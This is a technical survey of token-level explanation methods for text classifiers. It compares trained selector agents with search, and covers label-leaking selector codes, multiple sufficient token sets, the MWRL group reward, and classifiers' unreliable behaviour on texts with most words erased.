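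Systems that train the selector and the classifier together now commonly use smoothed choices. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) describes the standard version of such a system as sampling each token's mask with the Gumbel-softmax. Some systems, such as FEX, still use policy gradients, but needing to make discrete choices is no longer enough reason to use them.

But smoothing doesn't guarantee good explanations. Hase and colleagues tested a method that uses the Gumbel-softmax to adjust the scores for one text at a time, without training a selector. Random search had a better sufficiency score on all five longer datasets. On SNLI, it scored −1.54, compared with 17.55 for the Gumbel-softmax method.

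Smoothed masks also require access to the inside of the classifier, because training them involves passing derivatives back through the network. If a company offers its classifier only through an online interface, users can only send text and receive a label or probabilities. They can still use REINFORCE, which needs only the reward, but they would have to delete words or replace them with a symbol because they couldn't zero a word's vector as DIAG-NRE does. If the interface returned only labels, they would also need a reward based on whether the label changed.

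SIS and Parallel Local Search, like the agent, can query the classifier through an interface. An agent has an advantage over them only if it will explain enough texts to justify the queries it makes during training.

### How many texts it takes to break even

Suppose training takes Q classifier runs, a search takes s runs per text, and the trained agent takes a runs per text. The agent saves computation once the number of texts exceeds

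N = Q / (s − a)

For a DIAG-NRE agent, Q is about 110,000, with one attempt per sentence in each pass. The trained agent chooses tokens without running the classifier, but a careful user would run the classifier once to check that the kept tokens preserve the prediction, so a = 1.

| Search that the agent replaces | Classifier runs per text | Texts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| SIS, first set, 6-token sentence | 21 | 5,500 |
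| SIS, first set, 24-token sentence | 300 | 368 |
| Parallel Local Search, one size | 1,000 | 111 |
| SIS, first set, 120-token review | 7,260 | 16 |

These numbers are lower limits. Each training attempt also needs a forward and a backward pass through the agent, which could roughly quadruple the compute if the agent is as large as the classifier. Training five agents to find a good sparsity weight multiplies the compute again. The last row is surely much too low, because an agent needs far more attempts to learn which tokens matter in a long review than in a short sentence.

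The agent is still much better than search for the job that DIAG-NRE does, because running Parallel Local Search on 10,000 sentences for one relation would take ten million classifier runs. Search is the better choice for explaining a single prediction, such as why a classifier rejected one job application.

The break-even point can be much higher for other kinds of trained explainer. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict Shapley values, the scores that Shapley sampling estimates. The network learns from texts that already have reliable scores. Calculating those scores with 25 random orderings of the tokens took about 184 seconds per Yelp restaurant review on one graphics processor. Yang and colleagues report good results with about 5,000 training reviews, which would take about 255 hours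 to score.

After training, the network explains a review in less than 0.05 seconds. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with the 25-ordering scores. Direct calculation with three orderings did about as well, at 0.60, but should take around 22 seconds per review. If 5,000 training reviews are enough to reach 0.61, the network takes less total time than the three-ordering calculation after about 42,000 reviews, not counting the time to train the network.

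The count also starts again whenever the classifier changes, because an agent learns what one classifier responds to. A company that retrains its spam filter every month would need to train a new agent each time, or at least train the old one further. It could use a search on the new filter immediately.

### Mistakes on particular texts

Plain search tests its answer on the text it is explaining, whereas a learned agent applies a general rule that may be wrong for that text even if it works well on average.

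In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) measured how unevenly these errors fall. Like Yang and colleagues, they studied networks that predict Shapley values, so their figures don't measure errors in kept sets. In one example, a classifier labeled a pizza review negative. A slow, accurate calculation gave weight to "not amazing", but the trained explainer missed that phrase and highlighted "Better than".

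On Toxigen, a dataset for detecting toxic text, the explainer's mean squared error was 0.032. Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained a second network to predict which explanations would be poor. On the half of the texts where it predicted the best explanations, the mean error was below 0.007, so the other half averaged more than 0.057. A user can therefore learn little from the overall average about how far to trust a particular explanation. On Yelp reviews, the error was spread more evenly, with a mean of 0.11 overall and below 0.07 on the half predicted to be better.

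Their remedy is to use the fast explanation when it is likely to be good, and otherwise to blend it with a slower one calculated for that text. This improved the worst explanations even when only 20% of the texts got a slower explanation.

Errors in kept sets are easier to catch because one classifier run shows whether a set preserves the prediction. If it doesn't, the user can fall back on search. A set that preserves the prediction may still contain unnecessary tokens, but SIS can trim it with few classifier runs. If an agent keeps 12 tokens of a 120-token review, running SIS on those 12 takes 78 runs, compared with 7,260 for the full review. No single token can be dropped from the resulting set without losing the prediction.

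Yang and colleagues' results suggest that such combinations can work well. With two random orderings, direct calculation reached a correlation of 0.52 with the reference scores on Yelp. Starting from the trained network's predictions raised the correlation to 0.64. With five orderings the gain was smaller, from 0.69 to 0.71, as expected when direct calculation is already fairly accurate. An agent may likewise be most useful for providing good starting points for a short search.

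### When the choice of tokens gives away the label

Some trained selectors have a problem that search doesn't. In the system Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced in 2016, a selector picks words from a text and a predictor receives only those words. The two networks train together to predict the correct label, with penalties for keeping many words or scattered ones. This seems to guarantee a faithful explanation, since the predictor has no other input.

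But the two networks can also learn a code. Suppose the selector keeps only a full stop when it classifies a review as positive, and only a comma when it classifies one as negative. The predictor can learn which mark goes with which label. Its predictions would be accurate and the kept sets very short, but the punctuation would not explain why a review was positive or negative, because the selector would have classified it using words that the explanation leaves out.

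Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues showed that this happens in practice in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021). They tested L2X, a method that trains a selector and a predictor together, on images of handwritten digits. When the selector could keep only one of each image's 784 pixels, the predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits correctly. A single pixel can't show the shape of a digit, so the predictor must have identified the digit from the pixel's position.

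To confirm this, they trained a separate predictor on images with a random half of the pixels masked. Random masks carry no information about the digit, so this predictor could not learn the code. Given the pixels that L2X had selected, its accuracy was 11.4%, barely better than guessing among ten digits.

They also proved that such a code is the best solution to the training problem when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and every extra feature is penalized. The optimal selector then keeps at most one feature. A sentiment classifier with two labels and a 120-token review easily meets the second condition. Better training would therefore make the problem worse by bringing the networks closer to this solution.

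A selector can also leave out a feature that determines which others matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a blood test that doctors use to decide whether to rely on a heart scan or a chest X-ray. The selector can use the blood test to choose which of the two to keep, and the predictor can then infer the blood test result from that choice, so the blood test never appears in the explanation. In artificial data with a known feature of this kind, jointly trained selectors kept it only 24% to 62% of the time.

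Their method, REAL-X, prevents both problems by training the predictor on random masks, so it can't adapt to the selector. REAL-X kept the deciding feature every time. On the digits, its accuracy was 93.8%, and the separate predictor still reached 86.7% on the same pixels. Two radiologists ranked the explanations from four methods on 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

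On text, the kept tokens can look meaningless even when the predicted label is right. Yuan and colleagues trained a BERT-based selector and predictor to judge the aroma of beers from reviews. They counted a review as a failure when the label was correct, the selector had found at most 20% of the words that people had marked as relevant, and function words and punctuation made up more than a set share of the kept tokens. With that share set at 30%, 47.7% of the test reviews were failures, but this threshold is easy to exceed because such tokens are common in any English sentence. At 50%, 12.4% were failures. Some of these failures may come from a code between the selector and predictor, but the networks could also have used words about taste or appearance, which tend to go with a good aroma.

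Bassan and colleagues trained classifiers to output their own kept sets. These classifiers carry a similar risk, because the same network chooses the tokens and learns to classify what remains. In one version for handwritten digits, the network kept about five pixels on average and preserved its prediction 99.1% of the time when all the other pixels had random values. Five pixels seem too few for this unless the network had learned some sort of code.

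Freezing the classifier removes most of this risk, because it can't learn that a full stop means "positive" if its weights don't change. The agents in DIAG-NRE and FEX get their rewards from a frozen classifier, so they can only exploit associations it already has.

The network used to test the kept tokens also matters, however. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systems that test the tokens on the original classifier from those, such as L2X, that train a stand-in to imitate it. Even if the original classifier is frozen, the stand-in learns alongside the selector, so the selector can still learn to encode the prediction in its choice of tokens, and the stand-in can learn to decode it.

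Even a frozen classifier may respond strangely to text that is mostly blank. Suppose it gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 when the input contains only "the" and a full stop. An agent could keep those two tokens in every positive review and collect almost the full reward. A search could find the same pair, so both methods share this weakness. It arises because the classifier wasn't trained on such inputs, as Jethani and colleagues point out.

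Their separate predictor could flag "the" and the full stop as poor evidence of a positive review. But as Hase and colleagues note, it is a different model from the one being explained. If the original classifier relies on an irrelevant word, a separate predictor would give a low score to an explanation that correctly identified that word.

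## When several different sets of tokens suffice

A text can contain several sets of tokens that are each enough on their own for the classifier's prediction. Carter and colleagues found an example with their network for rating beer aroma. One reviewer called a beer's nose "phenomenal" and listed vanilla, bourbon, maple syrup and many other smells. The network rated the aroma above the threshold of 0.85, and the SIS search found three sufficient sets with no words in common.

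The rating stayed above the threshold after the search masked the first set, and again after it masked the second. A reader who saw only one of these sets would probably conclude, wrongly, that the prediction depended on those words.

Showing only one set can also hide a fault. Suppose either the word "superb" or the name of an expensive hotel chain is enough for a hotel-review classifier to predict "positive". A developer who sees only {superb} would think the classifier was working well, and would miss that it may be judging the chain instead of what the review says.

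For most of the beer reviews, SIS returned only one or two sets. SIS can undercount because its sets cannot share words. If a classifier needs any two of "clean", "quiet" and "friendly", there are three minimal sets. But once SIS has masked one pair, only one word is left, so it returns a single set. Carter and colleagues accept this limit because it keeps the search fast and the list short.

A complete list of the minimal sufficient sets could be too long to read. For example, if a classifier needs any 10 of the 20 favorable words in a review, there are 184,756 minimal sets. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), which uses the strict definition of sufficiency, also notes that one decision can have very many such sets.

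Some tasks probably have more sufficient sets of tokens than others. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) examined the passages people had marked as evidence in six datasets. The evidence was more redundant in the three tasks that classify a single text than in the three that depend on how a document relates to a query.

### Why an agent settles on one set

The agent is trained to increase its average reward, which is highest when it always proposes the highest-scoring set. Suppose {superb} and {not, bad} preserve a review's prediction equally well. In a 20-token review with η = 0.5, {superb} earns 0.025 more because it is one token shorter, so every attempt that returns {not, bad} lowers the average. If two sets tie, proposing both earns no more than always proposing one, so the reward doesn't encourage the agent to find the second.

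Agents such as DIAG-NRE and FEX also can't express "either A or B", because they choose each token independently. In a review where either "superb" or "excellent" is enough, an agent that keeps each word half the time returns "superb" alone, "excellent" alone, both words and neither word equally often, so half its attempts are wrong or redundant. No other probabilities do better if the two single-word sets are to come up equally often. The problem grows quickly with the size of the sets. With two non-overlapping sets of three tokens, an agent that returns them equally often returns one complete set and nothing from the other in at most 1 of 32 attempts.

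Training may not even reduce the pair to one word. Suppose the classifier's confidence is 0.95 with either word and 0.05 with neither, and the agent already erases the other 18 tokens. Erasing "superb" adds 0.025 to the reward if "excellent" remains, but subtracts 2.92 if it doesn't. Erasing "superb" therefore raises the expected reward only if the agent keeps "excellent" more than about 99% of the time. If the agent chose at random 10% of the time for each token, as in DIAG-NRE, it would keep "excellent" in at most 95% of attempts. It would then learn to keep both words, which is not a minimal set.

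An agent that decides on tokens one at a time, taking its earlier choices into account, can express "either A or B". For example, it could keep "excellent" only when it has erased "superb". But this doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the reward still favors a single set.

### Rewarding a group of attempts together

In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) change the reward so that an agent learns to find all the minimal sets. Their method, MWRL, needs only a test that accepts or rejects each proposed set. For text, the test could check whether the classifier's confidence stays above a threshold.

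They first prove that judging each attempt separately can't solve the problem in general, because proposing the same best set every time maximizes the sum of the separate rewards. This holds for graded rewards, such as the one in DIAG-NRE, and for pass-or-fail ones.

Some methods instead propose each set with a probability proportional to its reward. This produces variety, but it can't always separate minimal sets from sets with unnecessary tokens. Suppose one classifier has the minimal sets {a, b} and {d}, while another has {a} and {d}. Both accept {a, b}, so if the reward depends only on the set and whether it passed, {a, b} gets the same reward for both. The method will then either miss {a, b} for the first classifier or propose it for the second, where b is unnecessary. A method that rewards only the overall success rate also fails, because proposing the whole text every time always succeeds.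 The theorem shows that each of these approaches fails for some classifiers, not that it fails on every text.

MWRL assumes monotonicity, meaning that adding tokens to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Under this assumption, if a set passes the test, every larger set containing it would pass too. Tsui and colleagues call all these sets together the region that the attempt certifies. A smaller set certifies a larger region, which encourages the agent to drop unnecessary tokens. A different minimal set certifies a region that the others miss, which also encourages the agent to look for alternatives.

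To measure a region, imagine drawing words from the text at random, with each word included 70% of the time. A group's coverage is the probability that the draw contains at least one of its accepted sets. The credit for attempt i is

A_i = coverage of the whole group − coverage without attempt i

Suppose a review reads "not bad, would return", and the classifier predicts "positive" if it sees both "not" and "bad", or both "would" and "return". The agent makes four attempts. A random draw includes each word independently with probability 0.7, so each of the two minimal sets has a coverage of 0.7² = 0.49. The draw contains all four words with probability 0.7⁴ = 0.24, so the group's coverage is 0.49 + 0.49 − 0.24 = 0.74.

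| Attempt | Accepted? | Coverage without it | Credit | Credit minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad | yes | 0.593 | 0.147 | 0.029 |
| not, bad, would | yes | 0.740 | 0 | −0.167 |
| would, return | yes | 0.490 | 0.250 | 0.201 |
| bad, would | no | 0.740 | 0 | −0.132 |

A pass-or-fail reward would give the three accepted attempts equal credit. Here {not, bad, would} gets no credit because {not, bad} already certifies everything it does. The attempt {not, bad} gets less credit than {would, return} because, if {not, bad} were removed, {not, bad, would} would still certify part of the same region. Two identical attempts would both get zero, since removing either one would leave the certified region unchanged.

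The last column subtracts a baseline calculated from the other three attempts, which puts the redundant set below even the rejected one. These credits require no classifier runs beyond the one that tests each attempt.

A larger group of attempts is more likely to contain every minimal set. If a text has three minimal sets and the agent proposes each in at least 5% of its attempts, a group of 100 attempts has at least a 98% chance of including all three. But the agent can't learn about a minimal set it never proposes.

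### Three experiments, none on input tokens

Tsui and colleagues tested MWRL on logical formulas, chemical reactions and the internal parts of a language model. They suggest it could also find the parts of a prompt that are enough to preserve a model's answer, but they did not use it to explain a text classifier's predictions by its input tokens.

The first experiment used eight formulas with 14 variables each. A set of variables passed if making them true satisfied the formula. The formulas had 18.1 minimal sets on average. Tsui and colleagues sampled 128 attempts from each trained agent.

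| Training method | Accepted attempts that were minimal | Minimal sets found |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for passing only (GRPO or RLOO) | 0% | 0.0 |
| Size penalty (PPO) | 100% | 1.3 |
| Size penalty and a bonus for randomness | 12% | 4.3 |
| Size penalty, sampling in proportion to reward | 7% | 4.3 |
| MWRL | 76% | 12.1 |

These results strongly support the claim that the group reward finds more alternatives, but they don't show that MWRL is an efficient search. Each agent used 57,600 tests per formula in training, but 14 variables have only 16,384 subsets, so testing them all would have found every minimal set with far fewer tests.

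The second experiment is closer to explaining new texts, because a single agent had to handle cases it hadn't seen. Each case was a pair of chemicals for a Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, a reaction that joins two carbon-based molecules. The agent chose which of 14 reaction conditions, such as solvent and temperature, could differ from a standard recipe. A set of conditions passed if changing only those conditions could give a yield of at least 75%. The chemical pairs came from published reactions, but a simulator produced most of the yields.

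With 32 different attempts per pair, the agent found 48% of the minimal sets for new pairs and 50% for pairs it had trained on. Without a description of the chemicals, it found only 34% for new pairs. Agents trained separately for each pair found 67%.

A much simpler method, listing the 32 most common minimal sets from the training pairs, does better than the shared agent. Tsui and colleagues report that this list includes 63% of the minimal sets for new pairs. Compiling it requires the full answers for the training pairs, whereas the agent learned only from passes and failures. Even so, the comparison suggests that the agent made limited use of the information it had about each new pair.

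In the third experiment, Tsui and colleagues looked for circuits in the language model Qwen3-1.7B. A circuit is a set of internal components that is enough to reproduce a model's behavior. The model has 476 components of the kind they tested. To test a set, they replaced the output of each component outside it with that component's output on a different question. The set passed if this changed the model's next-token probabilities at most 20% as much as replacing all 476 components did.

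Across ten exam subjects, MWRL found an average of 8.9 circuits per subject from which no single component could be dropped. A greedy search, which removes components one at a time much as SIS removes tokens, found one per subject. To count as sufficient, a circuit had to score at least 0.80 on the questions used to find it, where 1 means that it behaves like the full model. On new questions from the same subject, the greedy search's circuits scored 0.42 and MWRL's scored 0.38, so neither method's circuits were sufficient beyond the original questions.

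### When adding a word reverses the label

Monotonicity often fails in language. Adding "not" to "great", for example, can make a positive phrase negative. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) measured how common such reversals are in SST-2, which contains phrases from movie reviews as well as whole sentences. They found that the labels differed in 24% of all pairs in which one text appears inside another. Of the 66,973 texts, 21% appear inside a text with a different label. These are the dataset's own labels, so a classifier that matched them perfectly would show the same reversals.

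Carter and colleagues' results also suggest that real networks violate the assumption. In the beer reviews, the first words SIS removed were generally evidence against the prediction, so putting them back would lower the score. As the search masked pixels in one image of a handwritten nine, the network's confidence fell below the 0.7 threshold, then rose above it again when far fewer pixels were left.

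Violations make MWRL's credits wrong. For example, a classifier might label the sentence "The food was not great, but the staff were superb" positive. The word "great" alone would pass the test, so MWRL would treat {not, great} as passing too, although the classifier would label that pair negative. In the phrase "never not funny", an attempt that keeps only "funny" removes all credit from an attempt that keeps the whole phrase. The agent then learns to return "funny" without the two negations that make the phrase positive.

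Tsui and colleagues describe a formal repair that counts a set as sufficient if any subset of it passes the test. This restores monotonicity without changing which sets are minimal. But applying it exactly requires searching the subsets of each proposed set, and the explanations remain just as misleading. For the restaurant sentence, {great} would still be listed, even though the reviewer said the food was not great.

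Training in the circuit experiment used the original test, which often violated the monotonicity assumption. When random components were added to circuits that had passed, 83% of the enlarged sets failed the test in Qwen3-1.7B and 56% failed in the larger Qwen3-8B. MWRL still found several circuits per subject, so it can be useful when monotonicity fails, but the guarantees that depend on monotonicity no longer apply. Nobody has measured how well MWRL handles negation in text.

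A stricter definition of sufficiency would exclude {great}. Weinbauer and colleagues call an explanation deletion sufficient if the prediction stays the same for every input between the explanation and the full text. For text, they consider only unbroken phrases. The word "great" fails because "not great" is classified as negative. "Superb" could pass, since any unbroken phrase that contains both "superb" and "not" also contains "great, but the staff were". In a 120-token review, at most 3,660 unbroken phrases contain a given word, few enough to check them all.

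The definition works less well for agents that can erase any token. Erasing the middle of the restaurant sentence leaves "not superb", so {superb} would fail the definition because of a phrase the reviewer never wrote.

### Checking and trimming any agent's output

For circuits, Tsui and colleagues use a weaker check that doesn't depend on monotonicity. They call an accepted set 1-minimal if removing any single element makes it fail, a property that SIS also guarantees. This check works on the output of any agent, including DIAG-NRE and FEX. Checking a kept set of ten tokens takes ten classifier runs, plus one to confirm the whole set is sufficient.

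If monotonicity holds, a 1-minimal set contains no smaller sufficient set. Otherwise it might contain one, as with "never not funny". Checking every smaller subset would show whether it does. This takes 1,023 runs for ten kept tokens, which is often feasible, but more than a million for twenty.

No efficient method is likely to remove this difficulty in general. Bassan and colleagues defined a set as sufficient if the prediction stays the same, with a given probability, when data from other inputs replaces everything outside the set. They proved that, under this definition, finding a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set is NP-hard for neural networks.

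Trimming can also help find alternative sets. Tsui and colleagues tested a version of MWRL that removes unnecessary elements from each accepted set during training, then rewards the trimmed set only if no other attempt in the group produced it. On the logical formulas, this version found 99% of the minimal sets, compared with 67% for the standard version. It needs up to one extra test for each element of every accepted set.

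The same trimming could be applied to repeated samples from an existing token-erasing agent, without retraining it. If the order of trimming varied, two samples that both contain "superb" and "excellent" might be reduced to different words. But an agent that has learned to keep only "superb" will rarely include "excellent" in a sample. In that case, masking "superb" and searching the remaining words, as SIS does, is a more reliable way to find the second set.

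## Whether a sentence full of gaps is fair evidence about the model

A set of kept tokens is only as trustworthy as the classifier's output on a text with most of its words erased. Classifiers normally train on complete texts, so such an input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. The agent may therefore learn to keep fragments that produce high confidence only by accident.

### Reducing a question to the word "did"

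Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* how strange such fragments can be. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly removes the least important word from a text until any further removal would change the prediction. A word's importance is how much the model's confidence in its prediction falls when the word is removed. Feng and colleagues estimated this for all the words at once from the model's gradients, and report that they found the same words this way as by testing every removal. They also followed several orders of removal in parallel to find the shortest fragments.

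Feng and colleagues tested three tasks. In SQuAD, a model picks out the answer to a question from a paragraph. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. In SNLI, it labels a pair of sentences as "implies", "contradicts" or "neither". They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI, leaving the paragraph, image or first sentence complete.

One SQuAD paragraph says that Nikola Tesla spent John Jacob Astor IV's investment on experiments in Colorado Springs. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was cut to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

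Most fragments were about this short. For each task, Feng and colleagues then took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly and gave people either the full inputs or the fragments. The last column shows how often people preferred the fragment to one of the same length made by removing words at random.

| Task | Average words left | Human accuracy, full input | Human accuracy, fragment | Preferred to random fragment |
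|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7% |
| SNLI, implies | 1.50 (all SNLI) | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3% |
| SNLI, neither | | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6% |
| SNLI, contradicts | | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9% |
| VQA | 2.30 | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6% |

People's accuracy barely fell on the "neither" pairs, probably because people choose "neither" when they have little information. In every other case it fell by at least 15 points, while the model's predictions were the same by construction. People found the fragments little or no better than random ones, except on VQA.

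Short fragments are easier to find in these tasks because the model still has a complete paragraph, image or first sentence. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, repeated the reduction on SQuAD and found that 40% of the questions shrank to nothing. In those cases the model picked the same answer from the paragraph alone, much as a classifier may give its default label to a blank text. The word "did" may also have been nearly irrelevant. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis, where the whole text is reduced, but they give no figures.

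### Why an agent faces the same hazard

Feng and colleagues guided their search with gradients, and an agent learns from a reward, but both methods favor short fragments that keep confidence high. Under the DIAG-NRE reward, "did" would score well. The question has nine tokens, so at η = 0.5 the brevity term is 0.44, and the rise in confidence from 0.78 to 0.91 adds 0.15, for a total of 0.60. "Tesla spend money" would score only 0.33 if it kept the confidence at exactly 0.78, so the agent would learn to prefer "did", even though it means nothing to a person.

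An agent might be less prone than a search to accidents in a single text. It uses the same weights for every text, so an odd response to one combination of words has little influence on what it learns. But if a classifier responds to a lone "did" in the same odd way across thousands of texts, the agent will learn to keep the word everywhere. A developer who saw the same meaningless word in so many explanations could easily mistake it for an important discovery about the classifier.

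### Flaw, faithful explanation or accident

Feng and colleagues argue that the fault lies in the model, which stays confident on nonsense because training rewards confidence in the correct label and never teaches it to be unsure when an input supports no label. They found the same behavior in versions of the SQuAD model saved early in training, which suggests that the overconfidence isn't simply a result of training for too long.

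Another of their examples supports this view. In a SQuAD paragraph, two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practiced in different places, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Input reduction removed "Broncos" first, and confidence stayed near 0.90 even though the question no longer identified the team. A question with one missing word is much closer to normal text than a lone "did", so this result is harder to dismiss as an accident. One could also confirm it without any gaps by replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" and checking whether the answer changes.

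Overconfidence may not be the whole explanation, though. Longpre and colleagues tested BERT and XLNet, two models that learn from large amounts of general text before they train on a task. Earlier research had found that such models are better at recognizing unfamiliar inputs, so they should need longer fragments. But the researchers still reduced SQuAD questions from an average of 11.5 tokens to 2.3 and 2.7 for the two models. BERT was more confident on the fragment than on the full question in 85% of cases.

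Longpre and colleagues also found that the fragments contain useful information. When they gave fragments made with a model trained on one dataset to models trained on others, the fragments closed 46.6% of the performance gap between random fragments and full questions. People answered 32% of BERT's fragments exactly right, compared with 17% of random fragments and 82% of full questions. A fragment can therefore look like nonsense to a person and still contain evidence that several models have learned to use.

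A faithful explanation can look wrong to people, as Carter and colleagues found with beer reviews. People had marked the sentences that described the aroma, but these sentences often failed to preserve the network's rating when everything else was masked. An explanation that matched the human choice would therefore often have been wrong. The words that SIS kept were more likely to fall inside the marked sentences when those sentences did preserve the rating (a correlation of 0.49), which would be unlikely if the kept words were pure accidents.

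*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reports similar evidence from images. Classifiers remained confident with 95% of an image masked, when people could no longer recognize anything in it. Some of the remaining pixels were valid statistical clues in the benchmark. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, pixels from the border of the image were enough to train a classifier that scored well on new images. A classifier that relies on such clues may fail outside the benchmark, but an explanation that points to them is correct.

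Hase and colleagues accept that, in a single trained model, erasing the tokens caused the change in confidence. They object that people expect the explanation to show what the classifier learned from its training data. On out-of-distribution inputs, the classifier's output also depends on its random starting weights and on settings chosen by the developer, which nobody expects an explanation to reflect.

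They illustrate this with a BERT classifier trained on a sentiment dictionary, in which every input is a single word. To explain its prediction for "superb", we replace the word with the mask symbol and measure the fall in confidence. But the mask symbol never appeared in the training data, so the classifier couldn't have learned from that data how to respond to it. Suppose we train the classifier twice with different random starting weights. Both versions give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but the first gives the mask symbol 0.50 and the second gives it 0.90. With a threshold of 0.80, the first version's kept set is {superb}, while the second's is empty because the mask symbol alone passes, even though both versions learned the same thing about "superb".

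Longpre and colleagues' results help show how large this problem is. They trained the same model with different random seeds and compared the resulting fragments by Jaccard similarity, the number of words the fragments share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 57.1%, compared with 13.8% for random fragments. Two fragments of two words each that share one word have a similarity of only 33%, so 57.1% is fairly high. The fragments depend on more than the random seed, but the seed still changes many of them.

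Seeds could also agree because every copy of BERT starts with the same general training. But fragments from BERT and from DrQA, an older model without that training, had a similarity of 32.1%, well above the 13% or so for random fragments. The data therefore seem to explain a good part of what survives reduction. The fragments shouldn't be treated as noise, but a particular word in one of them may not reflect anything the classifier learned.

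Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* how much a classifier's behavior on fragments can differ from its behavior on full texts. They trained a second BERT model to recognize whether an input was a full text, a kept set, or a text with the kept set removed. The combined system returned the original classifier's output on full texts, complete confidence in the label on kept sets, and no confidence in it on the remainders. For attention-based explanations of movie reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness score from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the accuracy on full reviews. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, while LIME scored 0.38 without the manipulation.

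Ordinary training wouldn't produce a system like this, but the result proves that two classifiers can agree on every full text and still have completely different sufficient sets. If an auditor used kept sets to check a loan classifier, a dishonest developer could make the classifier behave well on fragments but rely on the applicant's neighborhood in full applications.

### How the method of erasing changes the answer

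Some ways of erasing tokens lower a classifier's accuracy more than others. Hase and colleagues measured this for BERT and its variant RoBERTa on SNLI and SST-2, using five methods to erase a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. Since each method erased the same share of tokens, they attribute the differences in accuracy to how much the resulting text differed from the classifier's training data.

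| Method | What replaces an erased token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | Nothing, but the classifier ignores the token and the others keep their positions | One of the two best methods |
| Mask symbol | A special symbol | One of the two best methods |
| Deletion | Nothing, and the text becomes shorter | Up to 4.7 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | A list of zeros | Up to 10.5 points below the mask symbol (BERT, SST-2) |
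| Filling in | Plausible words, with the predictions averaged | Often more than 10 points below the best method |

DIAG-NRE erases words by replacing their vectors with zeros, a method that did badly in this test, though its smaller classifiers may respond differently from BERT. Carter and colleagues also found that zeros affected predictions more than a neutral replacement should, so they used the average word vector instead.

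The result for filling in is less reliable. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues erased ten random selections of tokens from each text and took the majority prediction. Filling in needs far more computation, so they used only one selection. A majority over ten selections draws on many more of the text's words, which gives the other methods an advantage. Filled-in words can also change the meaning. If a language model turns "not great" into "really great", a classifier that switches to "positive" is right about the new text, but its accuracy falls because it is still scored against the original label, "negative".

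A more basic objection to filling in gaps is that the filler often restores the original word. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) studied a method that scores each word by replacing it with BERT's suggestions and averaging the change in the prediction. When the word before "air balloons" was missing from a sentence, BERT gave "hot" a probability of 99.97%. The replacement was therefore almost always the original word, the classifier's prediction hardly changed, and "hot" got a score near zero. The score stayed near zero even when they randomized the classifier's last layer, so it had almost nothing to do with the classifier. BERT's top suggestion was the original word about 49% of the time on movie reviews and 60% on SNLI.

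An agent that erased words in this way could remove "hot" with almost no penalty, because BERT would put it back. The kept set would still contain enough information for the prediction but could leave out words the classifier relied on.

Pham and colleagues also found that explanations score better when the test erases words the same way the explanation method does. A method based on deletion scored best and the one based on filling in scored worst when the test deleted words, and the order reversed when the test filled in words. The same bias would inflate an agent's score if it were tested with the method of erasing used in its reward. For an agent trained with zero vectors, a fairer test would be to replace the erased tokens with the mask symbol, or delete them, and check whether the prediction still holds.

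These problems matter more for kept sets than for methods that erase one word at a time. In Pham and colleagues' tests, deleting a single word lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points, while deleting about half of the words, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26 points, although some of that loss must come from missing information rather than unfamiliar input. A kept set often leaves out far more than half. Filling in the gaps slightly but consistently improved LIME's explanations when Pham and colleagues judged them by removing the top-ranked words and retraining the classifier, so filling in may be more useful for large gaps than for single words.

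Some tests avoid erasing tokens completely. *Noiser* (2025), a method for explaining large language models, uses Zhao and Aletras's (2023) softer version of the sufficiency score. As *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes it, the test keeps each number in a token's vector with a probability equal to the token's importance score and sets the others to zero. A token with a score of 0.7 keeps about 70% of its numbers. This doesn't help with a finished kept set, because every token there has a score of 1 or 0, which makes the test the same as ordinary erasure with zero vectors.

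### Retraining the classifier to handle gaps

Researchers can train the classifier on texts with gaps instead of looking for a better way to erase tokens. In what they call Counterfactual Training, Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every text to each training batch, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This training improved accuracy on texts with erased tokens by up to 22.9 points and removed nearly all the differences between methods of erasing. Accuracy on full texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, with the largest loss, 1.5 points, on the medical trial reports of Evidence Inference.

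By training on many texts with words erased and the original labels kept, the classifier learns how often a text with these visible words and unknown others has each label. Its confidence on "great" with gaps around it is then an estimate based on data instead of an accident. This is why the original label is kept even when it may seem wrong for a particular text, such as one whose erased words included "not".

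After this training, many predictions became harder to explain with a few tokens. On SNLI, Parallel Local Search could previously find a few words that kept the classifier fully confident, but afterward even its best choices lost about 14 points of confidence (its best sufficiency score worsened from −1.65 to 14.16 points). Many of the earlier kept sets were therefore probably sufficient only because the classifier had never learned to lower its confidence when words were missing.

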